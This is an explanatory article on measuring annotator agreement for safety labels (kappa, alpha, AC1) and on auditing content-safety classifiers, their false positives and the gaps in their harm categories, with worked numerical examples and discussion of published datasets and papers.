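*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha as the most flexible choices for unordered labels. Alpha is a sensible default for a large project, where each person labels a different part of the data and some skip items.

### Rare harms and large catch-all classes

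Suppose annotators A and B both label the same 1,000 messages.

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: harmless | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two annotators agree on 980 of 1,000 messages, so raw agreement is 98%. Each flags 2%, so chance agreement for kappa is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. Alpha is also 0.49. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392, and AC1 is (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392), or 0.98.

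A simpler measure is agreement on the harmful label alone. Each annotator flagged 20 messages, and the other annotator flagged only 10 of those, so this agreement is 50%. The formula is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of messages both annotators flagged, b is the number only annotator A flagged, and c is the number only annotator B flagged.

| Sample | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on the harmful label |
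|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 messages, 2% harmful | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 | 50% |
| The same messages plus 9,000 recipes | 99.8% | 0.50 | 0.998 | 50% |
| 1,000 messages, half harmful | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 98% |

Adding 9,000 recipes that both annotators call harmless raises raw agreement to 99.8%, although the annotators agree no better than before about what is harmful. A large catch-all class can therefore produce high raw agreement and a high AC1 even when annotators disagree about harm. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless items, by contrast, 98% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.96, and the annotators do agree about harm.

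When a harm is rare and the annotators flag it about equally often, kappa is close to their agreement on the harmful label, which is what a safety team most needs to know. Many statisticians nevertheless treat a low kappa as misleading when raw agreement is high, a combination known as the "kappa paradox". *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends an alternative such as AC1 once one outcome makes up more than 60% of the items, which would rule out kappa for almost any sample of real traffic.

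*BanTMedQA* (2026), which presents a medical question-answering benchmark in Bangla, gives an extreme case. Two raters checked question-and-answer pairs, and each approved 95% of them. They agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, but kappa was −0.01 and AC1 was 0.89. The paper attributes the low kappa to the paradox. However, its figures imply that both raters rejected the same pair only about 0.2% of the time, which is about as often as if each had rejected 5% of the pairs at random. One rater's rejection was almost no evidence that the other would reject the same pair, and the high AC1 does not reflect this.

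*Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa across small samples, and a warning by Vach and Gerke (2023) that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being measured. Reporting both lets readers see the difference. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), two annotators sorted 100 security advisories into risk categories such as prompt injection, and their labels had a kappa of 0.76 and an AC1 of 0.95. These figures would fit yes-or-no decisions in which a category applied about 10% of the time and the annotators agreed on about 96% of them.

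Raw agreement can also mislead when the annotators are language models. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge the safety of the same chatbot responses in six languages. For advice in regulated fields and automated decisions about people, Command-A's verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched only 80% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.58. GPT-4o-Mini gave every response the same safety label, so its raw agreement was 100% and its alpha was undefined because Dₑ was zero.

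The full table of counts for each harm category is the most useful thing to report, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from it. *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises checking kappa separately for each category, since a good overall kappa can hide a bad one in a particular category. A team should also explain how it chose the items and whether the annotators had already discussed them.

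The team should also report how uncertain the agreement estimate is. In the sample of 1,000 messages, only 30 got a flag from any annotator, so the true agreement on the harmful label could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Adding suspected harmful messages to the sample gives a more precise estimate, but the team should report those results separately from those for random traffic.

### Agreement on difficult items

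Agreement also depends on how hard the items are. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, chose difficult prompts for their AIMS dataset. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training data in WildGuardMix, a public dataset of prompts labelled safe or harmful. From the rest of that data, they selected prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students described what each user wanted and rated the prompt as "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful".

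At least two students labelled 225 of the 1,275 prompts. When the researchers reduced the four levels to safe and harmful, kappa was 0.55. They defend the reduction by noting that most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. But "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbours too, and the reduction treats a slight difference between them as a complete disagreement. It also removes the difference between "completely safe" and "uncertain safe". Calculating alpha on the original four levels would have avoided both problems.

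The sampling lowers agreement because it removes the easy prompts. Suppose annotators agree on 99% of easy prompts and 75% of hard ones. If 5% of the prompts in a dataset are hard, the annotators agree on 97.8% of the dataset. On a sample of only hard prompts, the same annotators with the same guidelines agree on 75%. So a kappa of 0.55 on AIMS doesn't indicate bad guidelines, and it isn't comparable to a kappa from ordinary traffic.

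The students changed the WildGuardMix labels on 27.5% of the prompts, 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. These prompts came from the difficult range, so the result doesn't mean that more than a quarter of WildGuardMix is mislabelled. If that range contained 5% of the dataset and the students would have changed 3% of the labels outside it, they would have changed about 4% overall.

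Some of the changes also reflect the students' uncertainty. If both labels were fairly common, a kappa of 0.55 means two students disagreed on roughly a fifth of the prompts, so a different group of students would have changed many labels back. One test gives modest evidence that the new labels are better. Replacing the original labels with them raised a trained classifier's average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811.

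### Why annotators disagree

You can't tell from a low kappa why annotators disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes: annotators misunderstand the task or make mistakes, the policy leaves room for interpretation, or annotators hold different values. Missing context should count as a fourth, because neither clearer rules nor better annotators will fix it.

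| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rule | Add a ruling on the disputed point and give the items to new annotators. Agreement should rise | Put the ruling in the guidelines |
| Careless rater | Repeat some items and include others with obvious answers. A careless rater gives inconsistent answers or gets obvious items wrong | Retrain or remove the rater, and relabel their items |
| Missing context | Show more of the conversation without changing the rule. Agreement should rise | Make the item larger |
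| Different values | Use a clear rule and full context, then ask again weeks later. The same people should take the same sides | Have whoever owns the policy decide |

DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations (*DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), has several of these problems. The researchers asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label. Speed is weaker evidence of poor work than inconsistency, because some people read fast.

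Tests for careless or unusually strict raters work best when the team assigns items at random. The AIMS researchers gave each student prompts from a different part of the difficult range, so a student who flagged more prompts than other students may just have received more harmful ones.

Oesterling and colleagues studied DICES by training a simple model to predict each rater's labels, then comparing its rules with those of a model trained on expert labels. Some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't make clear whether either response was acceptable. Oesterling and colleagues describe using all 43,050 ratings, which would include those from the 19 raters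 the dataset's creators had removed, so some apparent misunderstandings may be carelessness.

Their models treat text as safe unless it has some feature that makes it unsafe. The researchers chose this design because they think it is easier to describe what makes text unsafe than to list everything that makes it safe, which is also the usual argument for a catch-all class. The models were 71% to 91% accurate at predicting labels in two other safety datasets. But the design cannot directly represent a reason for calling text safe, such as a slur appearing in a news report. It may therefore miss disagreements between annotators about exemptions, which named categories of harmless content can help to settle.

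To find out whether disagreement follows social groups, a team can compare agreement within each group with agreement between groups. *GRASP* (2023) provides a framework for this and applies it to DICES. But differences in values don't have to follow demographic lines. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to their different professional frameworks. If that is the cause, hiring more psychiatrists wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

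Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that it is sometimes hard to tell whether annotators disagree because a rule is vague or because their values differ. For example, annotators can disagree about whether a chatbot may change the subject when a user says something racist, and writing a clearer rule means choosing one side's values.

### Keeping or settling disagreement

In their 2015 article "Truth Is a Lie", Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued for keeping annotators' disagreement in the data. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* summarises their CrowdTruth approach, which holds that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in an item and that a team loses this information when it reduces the labels to one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites Barbara Plank's 2022 work, among others, for the related point that disagreement on some language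 tasks is systematic and not just noise. *PluriHarms* (2026) applies the argument to harm and warns that averaging away disagreement can leave AI systems with a narrow set of values.

DICES applies this view by publishing every rater's answers with their age group, gender and ethnicity. It also includes an expert label for each conversation, which differed from the raters' majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. A team that used only the expert labels would have a much stricter dataset than one that used only the raters' majority labels.

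Some of this disagreement reflects mistakes rather than values. The experts also define the raters' guidelines, so they presumably understood them better than the raters did. The scoring method adds errors too, because it counts a rating as unsafe if the rater answers "yes" to any of 16 questions. Someone who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions would rate about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues call for more work on separating sincere beliefs from mistakes.

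An enforced policy needs one answer, because a filter has to block a message or deliver it, and two users who send the same message should get the same result. This is the main objection to keeping annotators' disagreement in the data. A company with prescriptive guidelines therefore has to choose a reference label, but it can still store each annotator's answer alongside that label to see which rules people dispute and whose views conflict with the policy.

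Majority vote is the cheapest way to choose a final label. It corrects occasional slips well: if three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. It doesn't help if the same badly written sentence misleads all three. It can also discard a minority's view. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had identifiable reasons for calling some conversations unsafe that the majority considered safe.

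In adjudication, someone who knows the policy decides each disputed item. This is the best option for a policy that is enforced, but it costs more and doesn't correct mistakes that all the annotators made. The adjudicator should read the item before seeing the votes, so that the votes don't sway the decision.

A label distribution records the share of annotators who chose each label, and the classifier learns to predict that share. If 70% of annotators call a message harmful, the training penalty for predicting a probability p is

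−[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)],

which is smallest when p is 0.7. This suits a product that needs to estimate how many users would object to something. It takes many annotators, because with ten people the margin of error around 70% is nearly 30 percentage points, and even with the 104 remaining DICES raters it is about nine. The share also isn't the probability that a message breaks the policy. A message might get 70% because three in ten annotators weren't paying attention.

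### Discarding disputed items

Some teams avoid the choice by discarding disputed items. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard model for finance, healthcare and law. They generated 26,460 prompts and had three language models assign each prompt to one of 13 harm categories or to "unharmful". They kept a prompt only if at least two models chose the same category.

| Field | Prompts generated | All three models agreed | Discarded |
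|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 9,890 | 75.6% | 2.0% |
| Healthcare | 10,120 | 50.5% | 8.3% |
| Law | 6,450 | 68.7% | 3.6% |

The filter removed 4.8% of the prompts overall. It could remove a prompt that all three models labeled harmful if one labeled it violence, another harassment and the third hate speech. ExpGuard predicts only "safe" or "unsafe", so the team discarded usable training examples because of disagreements about categories that its classifier doesn't predict. The team could have kept those examples by comparing the safe-or-unsafe labels before the categories.

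Healthcare lost about four times the share of its prompts that finance did. The lost prompts probably include some of the hardest ones for a medical chatbot. Filtering a test set this way would inflate scores, so a better option is to put the disputed items in a separate test and report results on them.

The filter also affects how to read the project's agreement figures. Bank employees who co-wrote the paper checked the financial test items, and their agreement with the models' labels had a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. By then the filter had removed the items on which the models disagreed most, and the employees saw the models' label before choosing their own. Choi and colleagues take the result as support for the medical and legal labels too. That inference is weak, because the models agreed least in healthcare.

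### Agreement between language models

The ExpGuard team chose models from three developers to reduce the risk that all of them would make the same mistake. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* showed that models often give the same wrong answers, and Kohli has measured how much this reduces the value of a panel of models.

Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

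n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, n is about 2.2. Adding any number of similar models could raise it only to 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. The panel's majority answer was right on 72.0% of all pairs, about the same as the best single model (71.8%).

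These weren't safety labels, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" are answers that plenty of people gave. The correlation could be higher or lower for a harassment policy. A safety team can calculate it for its own models if it has some items with reference labels that didn't come from those models.

Shared training could explain much of the correlation. Models trained on similar text and human feedback may all have learned to treat questions about poisons as suspicious, and would then all flag a worried parent's question. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that automated judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels, even when the judges were of two different kinds. It couldn't determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or unwritten conventions that the human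 raters followed.

If people follow a rule that isn't in the guidelines, the models may be applying the written policy more faithfully than the people are, as probably happened with piracy in the Cisco comparison. More votes from similar models won't settle whether the models or the people are right, so someone who knows the policy has to read the item.

### Setting a standard

Many researchers look for a kappa of at least 0.8, or use Landis and Koch's scale, which labels 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their scale was arbitrary. No single cut-off can work for every label set, because 98% raw agreement can give a kappa of 0.49 or 0.96, depending only on how many of the items are harmful.

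A project can also get a higher rating on the scale by switching statistics. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* calculated both statistics for the same diagnoses of a personality disorder. Kappa was 0.565, which counts as "moderate", and AC1 was 0.757, which would count as "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes using the kappa scale for AC1 as inappropriate. Discarding difficult items also raises the score, as does writing a rule so narrow that annotators rarely flag anything.

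The level of agreement required should depend on the decision that the labels will support. Suppose a developer wants to choose between two classifiers with recalls of 90% and 92%, measured on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages. The second classifier catches 20 more harmful messages than the first. If annotators disagree about the labels of 100 of the harmful messages, using a different annotator's labels could reverse the result, even though kappa is about 0.90. The developer needs to settle most of those disagreements before trusting the comparison.

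The same labels might be good enough for training, where a classifier can tolerate some noise. The consequences of an error also matter. Someone should read any message that two annotators disagree about calling a bomb threat, whatever the overall kappa, but the team can usually ignore a disagreement over whether a harmless message belongs under "cooking" or "schoolwork".

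## Auditing a classifier and its label set

A classifier can fail on messages unlike its training data, even if annotators agreed on every item in that data. An audit looks for such failures by comparing an expert's new labels with the annotators' labels, the classifier's verdicts, or both. The team should fix its annotation guidelines if the annotators were wrong, and may need different training data or a different threshold if the classifier was wrong.

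### Sampling when harm is rare

A random sample of traffic is a poor place to start an audit because it contains so little harm. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of user prompts. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain none about two-thirds of the time, and an auditor would have to read about 250,000 to find 100 examples. Accuracy is also a poor measure, since an annotator who labeled every prompt free of self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time.

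OpenAI audited each harm category in its 2022 label set separately. Auditors took 10 random items that annotators had labelled as belonging to the category and 10 that the classifier had given a probability above 50%. They relabelled all 20 and calculated the F1 of the annotators' labels, treating their own labels as correct.

Suppose the results for harassment look like this:

| | Auditor: harassment | Auditor: not harassment |
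|---|---|---|
| Annotator: harassment | 14 | 2 |
| Annotator: not harassment | 2 | 2 |

F1 is 2 × 14 / (2 × 14 + 2 + 2), or 0.875. Reviewing the items that annotators labelled as harassment can reveal wrongful flags, while reviewing those the classifier suspected can reveal harassment that annotators missed.

This is a good routine check because it quickly shows which categories annotators find difficult. But 20 items are too few for a precise score, and one more wrongful flag in the example would lower F1 to 0.84. The procedure also can't find harassment that both the annotators and the classifier missed, since such messages appear in neither group of ten. The score measures the annotators' labels, so quoting it as the classifier's F1 would be misleading.

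Markov and colleagues also searched their training data for wrong labels. They periodically split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it hadn't seen. They listed every item whose label differed from the model's prediction, and auditors checked a random sample of the list. If more than 30% of the checked labels were wrong, annotators relabelled the whole list. This method is good at catching isolated mistakes but not consistent misreadings of a rule, because both models would learn the misreading.

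### A worked example

An auditor can measure the classifier itself by stratified sampling, which means dividing the traffic into groups, sampling each group separately, and scaling each result up to the size of its group.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages and its classifier flags 2,000 of them. A keyword search of the unflagged messages finds 20,000 that use the vocabulary of a harm category. Most of these should be look-alikes. The auditor reads 200 messages from each group.

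| Group | Messages | Harmful in a sample of 200 | Estimated harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 120 (60%) | 1,200 |
| Apparent look-alikes, let through | 20,000 | 4 (2%) | 400 |
| Everything else, let through | 978,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated total is 1,600 harmful messages, of which the classifier caught 1,200, so its estimated recall is 75%.

That estimate assumes there is no harm at all among the other 978,000 messages, which a clean sample of 200 can't establish. If a share p of a large group is harmful, the chance of finding nothing in n random messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

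p ≈ 3 / n.

With n = 200, as much as 1.5% of the group could be harmful, which is about 14,670 messages. In that case recall would be 1,200 / 16,270, or about 7%. Larger clean samples narrow the range:

| Clean messages read | Harmful share could be as high as | Missed messages in the group | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 14,670 | 7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 978 | 47% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 98 | 71% |

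These limits ignore sampling error in the two smaller groups. Finding four harmful messages in 200 apparent look-alikes is compatible with a true rate of 5%, or 1,000 messages. Recall would then be 55% even if everything else were harmless. Reading 2,000 of the apparent look-alikes would reduce this uncertainty a lot and take much less time than reading 30,000 ordinary messages, which would take one person 250 hours at 30 seconds each.

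An auditor can also use the groups that Markov and colleagues used to select training items: random items, items with high scores, and items with scores close to 0.5. They found up to 22 times as many harmful examples this way. The auditor has to record each group's size, because otherwise the high-scoring items would make harm look far more common than it is.

A language model can review much of the content in an audit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) measures recall against violations identified by a consensus of ten model-grader judgements. Graders can make the same mistake, so a person should still check a sample, including items that the graders unanimously called harmless.

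Like an adjudicator, the auditor should label each item before seeing anyone else's verdict. The sample should also include items on which the classifier and the reference label agree. HaloGuard's developers left these items out of their review.

### Errors by kind of harmless material

After finding the false positives, the auditor sorts them by kind. *HateCheck* (Röttger et al., 2021) popularized this approach for hate speech. Each of its 29 small tests covers one kind of statement. Eighteen contain hateful statements, and 11 contain harmless ones that resemble them, such as reclaimed slurs, insults aimed at objects, and posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Perspective and two classifiers trained on academic datasets often flagged the posts condemning hate, which a single overall score would not have shown.

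*XSTest* (2024), by some of the same researchers, applied the idea to chatbots that refuse harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe counterparts. One type of safe prompt uses an alarming word with an innocent meaning, as in "How do I kill a Python process?" Developers soon began using it to test classifiers too.

The unsafe counterparts are essential because a classifier that flags nothing would make no mistakes on the safe prompts. Karne's guard model came close to flagging nothing after training on look-alikes from OR-Bench.

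A small test can reveal a serious weakness more easily than it can rule one out. *XSTest* has 25 safe prompts of each type, and a classifier that flags none of the 25 could still wrongly flag about 11% of such prompts. Newer collections include *FalseReject* (2025), which has about 16,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, in 44 categories, and PIDS-Bench, which is for prompt-injection detectors.

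Many other benchmarks contain no harmless prompts. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes training small classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3. The researchers chose five public benchmarks for their tests, including SimpleSafetyTests and the public AILuminate samples. They found that every prompt was unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score on all five.

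They therefore set aside 600 harmless prompts, with extra weight on those that resemble violations. Their smallest generative model flagged 3.8% of them, against 4.8% for Llama Guard 3. The difference is about six prompts, so it isn't good evidence that the small model is better, but it does suggest that a much smaller model can keep its false positives at a similar level.

Easy harmless prompts can make any classifier look good. The overall false-positive rate is an average of the rates for each kind of harmless prompt, weighted by that kind's share of the harmless prompts in the test. Suppose a classifier passes every school mathematics question but wrongly flags 10% of look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If the harmless prompts are 5% look-alikes and 95% mathematics, its false-positive rate is 0.5%, but with 80% look-alikes the rate rises to 8%.

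An average false positive rate can also hide differences between ordinary subjects. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers wrongly flagged a far larger share of questions in a difficult science exam than of chemistry questions in a general exam, and an average of the two rates would describe neither exam. An audit should report the false positive rate for each kind of harmless material and the number of items tested, then weight these rates by each kind's share of real traffic to calculate an overall rate.

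### Comparing label sets

A team needs to map its label set to another one to compare its results with a public benchmark or switch to another vendor's classifier. Cruz Filho and colleagues combined AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories because some hazards had too few public examples to train on separately.

| Category in the smaller set | AILuminate hazards it contains |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons |
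| Hate and defamation | Hate; defamation |
| Sexual content | Sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; sexual content |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Sensitive information | Privacy; intellectual property; also confidential company information |
| Harmful advice | Specialised advice, and some harms outside that hazard |
| Illicit acts | Nonviolent crimes |

Each of the 12 hazards maps to one of the seven categories, but some categories cover several hazards, so converting categories back to hazards is harder. To compare their results with AILuminate, Cruz Filho and colleagues expand each category into all its original hazards, a step they describe as lossy. For example, if the classifier flags an erotic story about adults as "sexual content", the expansion also lists it under child sexual exploitation.

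Suppose 100 messages get the "sexual content" label, of which 90 are erotica, eight involve sexual crimes against adults and two involve child exploitation. Expanding the label into these three hazards lists all 100 messages under each one. Only 2% of the messages listed under child exploitation belong there, even though the classifier made no mistakes. Someone has to reread the messages to recover the original hazards, because the broader label doesn't distinguish between them.

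The two additions create a different problem, because a leaked product plan counts as "sensitive information" in the smaller set but may fit neither of the corresponding AILuminate hazards. Before comparing totals, a designer should record whether each category is the same as, broader than, narrower than or partly outside its counterpart. This requires comparing definitions, because published categories with the same name can be defined differently.

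Cruz Filho and colleagues did not score other guard models on their seven categories because those models use different label sets. Comparing only "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts avoids having to map one set of categories onto another, but each label set still defines "unsafe" differently.

The results can also vary enormously from one benchmark to another. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, present a detector that uses a chatbot's internal activity, and they compare it with four unnamed guard models. The F1 scores for two of those guards, in percent, include:

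| Benchmark | Guard A | Guard C |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| HarmBench | 97.6 | 78.4 |
| XSTest | 86.9 | 84.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 66.1 | 96.9 |
| ToxicChat | 52.9 | 71.8 |

Guard A leads by 19 points on HarmBench and trails by 31 on WildJailbreak. We can't tell from the scores how much of this difference comes from different kinds of attack, different policies or mistakes in the reference labels. Such mistakes can be common among difficult items, as the relabelling of part of WildGuardMix showed. Averaging the scores would produce a ranking, but it would depend on the choice of benchmarks.

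Even with identical policies and perfect labels, F1 depends on the share of harmful items in the test set. A classifier with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.88 when half the items are harmful and 0.42 when 1% are. To choose between two classifiers, a team should take a sample of its own traffic, label it according to its own policy, run both classifiers on it, and compare their recall at the same false-positive rate.

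### Child abuse in different label sets

*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) compares 174 categories from 17 label sets, including those of commercial classifiers, usage policies and child-safety benchmarks. Many of the sets mention child abuse but put it in different places. The table adds two examples from outside the study: the seven-category set and content-moderation company Hive's documentation for its detector of child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

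| Label set | Where child abuse appears | What gets the label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Under violent crimes, with a separate category for sexual exploitation | A chatbot's response |
| Azure AI Content Safety, from Microsoft | Under sexual content | Content |
| KORA, a child-safety benchmark | Under domestic harm and neglect, among other categories | A chatbot's response |
| Hive's detector | "CSAM", alongside "pornography" and "other" | An image or video |
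| The seven-category set | Under sexual content, with erotica | A prompt |

A company that replaced Azure's classifier with Llama Guard might see a fall in "sexual content" only because Llama Guard counts sexual exploitation separately. Hive's detector distinguishes abuse material from legal pornography, a distinction missing from the seven-category set. But Hive's "other" class presumably includes everything from family photographs to footage of a shooting.

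Egal and Taskin also sorted the categories by what their definitions describe. Of the 174 categories, 104 describe a model's output, 25 describe what the user intends, and 15 describe the user's situation or the system's effect on the user. The remaining 30 definitions were too vague to sort, including all 13 from WildGuard.

None of the 144 categories that could be sorted covers a child who reveals that someone is hurting them. Suppose a child asks for help with homework about volcanoes and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. The child has no harmful intent, and a helpful answer about volcanoes contains no harmful content. Under most label sets, the conversation would be labeled "safe" even though the child is in danger.

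### Looking for harms the set lacks

Egal and Taskin found that gap by reading definitions. An auditor can also make a table of who might cause a harm and who might suffer it, then look for combinations that no category covers. For example, a chatbot might harm a user, a user might harm someone else, or someone else might harm the user. This takes an afternoon and needs no data, but it can only find gaps that fit the table's headings.

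Egal and Taskin tested what happens without such a category by writing five conversations in which a child reveals possible harm and trying each on six chatbots. No chatbot asked the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six recognised the harm when a child said that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret, but none clearly recognised it in the volcano conversation.

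Thirty responses are too few to estimate how often chatbots miss such disclosures. The two researchers agreed on the score for 24 of the 30, and all six disagreements concerned the conversation about the friend. The test measured chatbots' replies rather than classifiers' outputs. Its results support the need for a proper test of these systems more strongly than they support the claim that the missing label caused the poor replies.

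Adding a category would create its own problems. Children often complain that a parent shouted at them, so a sensitive classifier would flag many ordinary family arguments. Most classifiers' flags also lead to blocking or refusal, which would be a terrible response to a child asking for help. Telling a parent could be dangerous if that parent is the abuser. Designers therefore have to decide what a flag should trigger before annotators start applying the label. Egal and Taskin don't propose a detector, but they argue that naming the case would at least let people measure how well chatbots handle it.

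To find gaps that nobody thinks to look for, the auditor needs real traffic and a detector that doesn't depend too heavily on the existing label list. Anthropic built one by having its chatbot, Claude, review its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the system adds after each of Claude's responses. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

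Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier and exclude harmful conversations that both systems missed, so recall on all harmful conversations could be well below 78%.

The 1% is uncertain because the stronger classifier can miss misuse. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations. Self-assessment would flag 780 of those and 9,990 others, so only about 7% of its flags would match. But some of the 9,990 may be misuse that the stronger classifier missed, which is what an auditor is looking for. The urgency score and written reasons help reviewers decide which conversations to read first.

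Anthropic has used the system since June 2026. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped improve the company's other classifiers. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), describes a case in which the system found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. According to the report, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends its safety team the accounts with several high-priority flags in a day. Grouping makes the 1% rate much more manageable, because mistakes tend to be scattered across many customers while an abuser produces many flags from one account.

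The same report describes an experiment in which Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment. Claude's recall on the missing type barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above roughly 80%. This is encouraging if a list of harms is incomplete, but Claude had certainly read about fraud before this training, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a new kind of harm that neither the model nor its developers would recognise.

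A team without such a system can run a general language model over a sample of its catch-all class and ask what harm, if any, each conversation might involve. The model should answer in its own words, because a fixed list of options would reproduce the label set's gaps. People then have to read the suspicious conversations and decide whether they call for a new category or a clearer definition of an existing one.

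### Versions and relabelling

When an audit leads to a change in the label set, the old and new labels no longer mean the same thing. The team should store the version number of the definitions and guidelines with every label. It should also keep the old label when it adds a new one, so that it can later check whether the classifier or the rule changed.

How much relabelling a change requires depends on its type.

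| Change | Older items to recheck |
|---|---|
| Rename a category | None |
| Merge two categories | None |
| Split a category | Items with the old label |
| Narrow a definition | Items with the label |
| Broaden a definition | Items without the label |
| Add a category | Items without a matching label, including the catch-all class |

Broadening a label's definition creates a lot of work because any item without the label might now qualify, and almost every item in the dataset lacks it. The team can first recheck the items most likely to qualify, then use a stratified sample to estimate how many it has missed. If it doesn't have time to recheck everything, it should start with the test set, because otherwise a classifier's correct answers under the new definition will be scored as errors wherever the old labels remain.

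Relabelling also lets auditors compare results over time. Suppose a company finds 90 cases of harassment per million conversations in one quarter and 120 in the next, after extending its definition to cover attacks on public figures. An auditor relabels a large sample from the earlier quarter under the new definition and gets 115 per million. Most of the increase comes from the new definition, and the remaining five cases per million could easily be sampling error.

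Outsiders need version information too. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) gives its effective date, November 12, 2026, and links to the previous version, so a researcher can check which rules applied to an older conversation. OpenAI's Moderation API offers dated snapshots such as "omni-moderation-2024-09-26" as well as "omni-moderation-latest". A developer who chooses a dated snapshot can keep the same classifier until they are ready to test another. In June 2026, OpenAI published category definitions and test results for the 2024-09-26 snapshot.

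Some classifiers don't show users a version number. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which measures how often Claude Fable 5's safety classifier blocks harmless exam questions, warns that the classifier can change while the model's name stays the same. Its results therefore apply only to the time of the test. Anyone who measures a hosted classifier should record the date and regularly repeat a small fixed test, since a sudden change in the results may be the only sign of an update.

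### OpenAI's image classifier

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for detecting CSAM, including AI-generated images, along with a model card, which is a document that describes a model's data, intended uses and performance. OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026) has separate sections for the definitions, the dataset, tests on stored images, tests on live traffic, how to interpret precision in live traffic, performance by demographic group and known limitations. This is close to what an auditor needs, because readers can see what the labels mean alongside the scores.

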